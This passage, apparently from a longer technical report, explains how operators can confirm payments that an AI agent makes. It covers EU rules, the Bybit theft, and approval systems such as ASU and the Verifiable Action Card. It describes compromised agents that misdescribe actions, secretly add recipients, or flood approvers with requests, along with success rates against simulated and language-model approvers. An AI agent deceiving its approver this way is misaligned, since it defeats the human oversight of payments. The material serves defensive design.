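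The regulation lets a customer order and confirm a payment on the same phone, provided the bank takes precautions such as using a separate secure environment for its software and checking that nobody has altered the device. An operator whose agent works on his phone would therefore need to go beyond what the regulation requires and confirm payments on a second device that the agent can't use.

Exemptions allow a bank to skip the code for payments of up to 30 euros within certain limits, payments to payees on a list the customer has approved, and payments that the bank's risk analysis rates as safe. An agent could therefore make many of its payments without the operator seeing a confirmation.

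The rule for batches of payments has another gap. The code must cover the total and the payees, but the text doesn't mention the individual amounts. Suppose the operator approves 250 euros for Jana Novak and 900 euros for his landlord. If malware swaps the two amounts, the total and the payees stay the same, so the rule as written doesn't require the code to become invalid. A careful bank would have the code cover each amount anyway.

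A new EU regulation on payment services will also cover strong authentication. Member states' ambassadors approved the reform package in April 2026 (Agence Europe, *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). The Council adopted its position on October 29, but Parliament had not yet voted a few days later (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026).

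### The Bybit theft

A separate display helps only if people can understand what it shows. On February 21, 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

Bybit's staff thought they were approving a routine transfer between two of the company's own wallets. Several of them had to sign it, each with a hardware wallet, a small device that holds a signing key and has its own screen. They prepared the transaction on the website of a company called Safe. Attackers had tampered with the site so it displayed the routine transfer but sent the hardware wallets a different transaction, which replaced the program controlling Bybit's funds. Once enough people had signed, the attackers could take the funds.

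The hardware wallets showed the transaction as technical data, including long strings of characters computed from it, which a person can't read as an amount or a purpose. Cryptocurrency users call approving such data blind signing. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last to sign, said afterwards that he had not fully checked the details on his device.

Requiring several signers didn't help because they all relied on the same false web page to explain what their devices were showing. They could have computed the expected string on an independent computer and compared it with the one on the device, but few people would do this for every routine transfer. They would have had a much better chance of noticing the attack if their devices had displayed "replace the program that controls this wallet".

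### Turning an agent's request into a card

An agent doesn't always work by clicking. It can also make a tool call, a structured request such as "pay, amount 250, currency EUR, account ending in 4417". *Approve What, Exactly?*, published in October 2026, presents a system called ASU, for Agent Step-Up, that asks a person to approve such calls on a phone. If the operator's bank accepted payments this way, the transfer to Jana Novak would work as follows:

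1. The agent sends the call to a gateway, a program on a separate computer. The gateway holds the credentials for making payments, and the agent has no access to them.
2. The gateway converts the call into a fixed description, Δ, in a standard format. It lists the tool, every argument and its type, all recipients, the session and an expiry time. The agent's own explanation is not part of it.
3. The gateway computes a digest, h = SHA-256(Δ), a short fingerprint that would change if any detail of the description changed.
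4. If the gateway's policy requires approval, it stores the call and gives the agent only a reference number.
5. The operator opens the gateway's approval page on his phone. The page shows a card drawn from Δ, with the amount and the full account number.
6. When he approves, a passkey on the phone signs a challenge that contains the digest, the reference number and a random number. A passkey is a signing key that the phone uses only after a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.
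7. The gateway checks the signature. When the agent returns with the reference number, the gateway carries out the stored call, once. If the agent now supplies different details, the gateway refuses.

The agent can choose some of the text on the card, such as a payment reference, so the gateway has to prevent misleading formatting. It makes invisible characters visible, keeps the agent's labels separate from the gateway's, and lists every recipient in the title. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.

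Existing agent software often doesn't tie a user's approval to the specific action approved. One study examined ten widely used packages and was able to measure this link in eight approval mechanisms. In four of the eight, someone could change the action after the user had approved it.

### Test results

The evaluation used 27,108 scripted trials and 609 task-and-attack pairs from AgentDojo, a standard security test for agents. No people took part. Simulated approvers decided by fixed rules, and in a separate test 15 language models acted as approvers.

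| Test | Comparison | ASU's card |
|---|---|---|
| Action changed after approval | Succeeds every time if the approval names only the session | Never succeeds |
| Forged description, approver checks what is shown against the task | 54% succeed when the agent writes the description | 3% succeed |
| Forged description, approver believes the agent | 54% succeed when the agent writes the description | 54% succeed, or 5% if the card omits the agent's explanation |
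| Language models catch an attack | 30% caught from the agent's description | 98% caught |
| Language models refuse a harmless near miss | 0% refused from the agent's description | 16% refused |

The drop from 54 to 3 percent assumes an approver who compares the whole card with the task and never overlooks a difference. The researchers describe this as an upper bound that no person would reach. The remaining 3 percent were actions that the gateway's policy allowed without approval. The third row shows that an approver who believes the agent's explanation gains nothing from the accurate details beside it.

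The language models had an easier job than the AI judges in the previous section because they compared one short card with one task instead of reviewing a whole run. In one example, the agent followed its instruction to email a report but secretly added a second recipient. All 15 models approved the agent's description, which omitted that recipient, but refused the card.

Most of the refusals of harmless requests came from a flaw in the test. The test used placeholders in place of message text, and 88 of the 103 refusals cited a placeholder. Without those, the rate would be about 2 percent, which could still be a nuisance. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, a 2 percent rate would mean about 20 false refusals for every attack caught, although ordinary requests should be easier to judge than near misses.

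In a comparison relevant to the European rule, the researchers tested a card that showed only the payee and the amount, using a simulated approver who sometimes overlooks details. When the agent described its actions honestly, 20 percent of attacks succeeded with this card and 6 percent with the full one. The short card left out details such as the text of an email or an extra recipient. An amount and a payee may be enough for a bank transfer, but agents also do many other things that need approval.

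### Did the phone help?

The ASU researchers found no measurable difference between showing the card on the phone and showing the same card on the agent's own computer, where the operator clicked to approve. The two versions gave the same results in every AgentDojo test and in 137 of 140 combinations of attack and approver.

The other three combinations differed because only the phone version offered an "allow similar" option, which approves later actions of the same kind. This option reduced one attack's success rate from 20 percent to zero with the approver who sometimes overlooks details. With a careless approver, it raised the success rate from 30 to 70 percent because one approval then covered several actions.

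None of the tests compromised the host's display, so the card on the computer was always accurate and a phone couldn't improve on it. The result applies only to the lowest of the three threat levels, where a second device isn't strictly necessary. An attacker who controls the host can redraw the card or click "approve", and no test measured how much a phone would help in that case. Unlike a click on the host, the phone also produces a signature that the bank could later show to someone else.

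### The Verifiable Action Card

A card on the host can also work with an agent that uses ordinary web pages. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built one into a browser. Just before the agent submits a form, the browser reads the destination, recipient and amount from the form itself, including hidden fields. It displays them in its own window frame, where the web page can't draw, with "Deny" as the default. The card shows a warning if the user never mentioned the recipient or the amount, or if the user's task shouldn't involve submitting a form. When the form leaves the browser, the software blocks the submission if the recipient or amount differs from the approved one.

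The test used 24 scenarios and several AI models. Without confirmation, 78 percent of attacks succeeded. A conventional confirmation that repeated the label on the web page's button reduced the rate only to 72 percent, while the Verifiable Action Card reduced it to zero. Agents completed 78 percent of legitimate tasks with the card and 80 percent without it.

These figures also come from a simulated user, who rejects everything the card marks as risky. The zero therefore means that the software marked every attack that reached it, but it is little evidence of how many a person would have stopped. The published procedure recognises a recipient by the form field's name or by a value that looks like an email address, and keeps only one recipient per form. A page with unusual field names could leave an account number off the card.

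The card relies on an uncompromised browser and operating system, so it would fail on a fully compromised host. It also depends on the structure of the web page. Irshad and colleagues leave agents that work from screenshots to future research, although the browser could presumably read the form regardless of how the agent filled it in.

### Passkeys and devices with their own screens

A phone's passkey does not display what it signs. In ASU the operator reads a web page from the gateway, and the passkey signs the challenge that the page supplies. The page could show the card for 250 euros but supply the challenge for a different stored call. The agent can't reach the page, but the operator has to trust the gateway and the phone's browser as well as the hardware that holds the key. The researchers checked ASU's design with Tamarin, and its main guarantees hold only if the page shows the call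 being signed. When they removed that assumption, Tamarin found this attack.

A hardware wallet with its own screen depends on less software, because the device that holds the key also displays the text. Breckenridge and colleagues built their prototype, Countersign, for Android phones, iPhones and Ledger hardware wallets, with about 150 lines of core code for each. The wallet still has to show the data in a readable form, which the devices in the Bybit theft did not do.

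Many signing devices have no screen. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) studies agents that use such hardware to sign documents and software. The hardware protects the key from theft, but it can't distinguish a signature the operator wants from one that an attacker has persuaded the agent to request.

In the proposed solution, the operator registers the digest of the intended document before the agent reads anything from outside. The system then refuses to sign any other document. If nobody has registered a digest, it asks a person. In 144 trials, this and several other safeguards reduced successful attacks from 18.1 percent to zero. An AI model that checked requests along the way was much less reliable. It approved the wrong document in all 60 trials in which that document had a plausible file name.

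For the transfer, the operator could likewise enter the details on the phone before the agent starts. The phone would then alert him only if the bank's copy of the order differed. For a regular payment, he would have to type the details only once.

### How carefully people check

Most of the figures above come from simulated approvers, so they don't measure how often real people would notice a wrong payment. AlZomai, AlFayyadh and colleagues tested this in 2008 by having people use a simulated online bank that sent the payment details and a code by text message. About 21 percent of attacks succeeded when they changed at least five digits of the account number, and about 61 percent succeeded when they changed only one. The 61 percent is close to a worst case for a changed payee, since a thief's own account number would usually differ in more digits.

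People can miss much larger changes. In a 1998 experiment, the psychologists Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin had someone stop pedestrians to ask for directions. Two people carrying a door then walked between them, and a different person took the questioner's place behind it. Eight of the 15 pedestrians continued the conversation without noticing. Like the pedestrians, an operator who last thought about a payment ten minutes ago has to compare what he sees with what he remembers.

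Attention also fades with repetition, which psychologists call habituation. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed people for three weeks as they installed apps on their phones, and reported in 2018 that participants heeded permission warnings less and less. Warnings that changed appearance lost much less of their effect. Varying the look of an approval card might help too, but it would also make a forged card harder to recognise.

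An attacker can exploit this by making a compromised agent ask for approval repeatedly. In the ASU tests, this always succeeded against the simulated approver who sometimes overlooks details. Limiting the number of requests reduced the success rate to between 45 and 60 percent. The researchers also modelled an approver who becomes more careless with each request. With their middle estimate of fatigue, attacks succeeded in 35 percent of sessions when the system asked about everything, and in 31 percent when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Asking less often helped only a little because most of the attacks that still succeeded used actions the system no longer asked about.

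### Why a click can't go on a card

A structured payment call contains everything the operator needs to check, but a click is only a pair of coordinates, so displaying it on a card would not help him check the action.

Signing the click wouldn't help either. Write E for the effect of an action on the service. For a structured call q that names the full account number, the effect is E(q), so a signature on q settles what will happen. For a click at (x, y), the effect is

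E(x, y, s),

where s stands for everything else that matters: the page on the screen, the values in its fields and the code behind its buttons. A signature on x and y leaves s open, and s is what a compromised host controls. Adding a screenshot to the signature would cover the visible part of s, but not the code behind the button.

The effect of a structured call can still depend on data outside the call. For example, "Pay saved payee number 3" can send money to a different account if someone edits the list of payees. The gateway therefore has to replace the saved payee's number with the actual account number, and do the same for other such references, before it draws the card.

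A click can still lead to a readable card if trusted software waits until the click has produced a structured request. The systems described here do this in different places:

| Where software reads the action | Example | What has to be honest |
|---|---|---|
| In the browser's form, before submission | Verifiable Action Card | The host's operating system and browser |
| In the request on its way to the bank | ZTIC | The USB stick and the bank |
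| In the order the bank has received | A message or app that shows the payment | The bank and the phone |
| In a tool call, without any clicks | ASU | The gateway, the phone and the service |

The later the software reads the action, the less of the host the operator has to trust. But a click may take effect without producing a readable request. In a remote desktop, the network carries only mouse movements and pictures, so a stick like ZTIC would have no payment form to read. On a chat page, one click may send a message that the service treats as final, with no order for anyone to confirm.

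### Watching and confirming compared

| | Camera on the host's screen | Order on the phone's own display |
|---|---|---|
| **What it needs from the service** | Nothing for a warning; cooperation to block an action reliably | A readable order, directly from the service or through a gateway or stick |
| **What it covers** | Everything visible, including the steps before a payment | Only actions that someone has classed as needing approval |
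| **Fully compromised host** | Reads the false display correctly | Shows the real order |
| **What the operator does** | States the task in advance and responds to alarms | Reads each order and approves or refuses it |
| **Likely failures** | Misread digits, missed changes, false alarms | Approval without reading, or a display he can't understand |
| **What the device learns** | Everything on the monitor | The details of the order |

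Confirmation is stronger for the payment itself, because the operator approves the order the bank will carry out. It also needs much less technology than a phone that reads a monitor. But it takes up the operator's attention, and each request makes him less likely to read the next one properly.

A camera can record what the agent does between confirmations. On its way to the transfer form, the agent might open private messages or change a setting that the bank doesn't ask the user to approve. Neither step would trigger a confirmation, but both may be visible on the screen. Screenshots from the operating system would work as well if the system hasn't been compromised, so a camera is useful mainly when the operator can't install screenshot software or doesn't want to rely on the host to run it.
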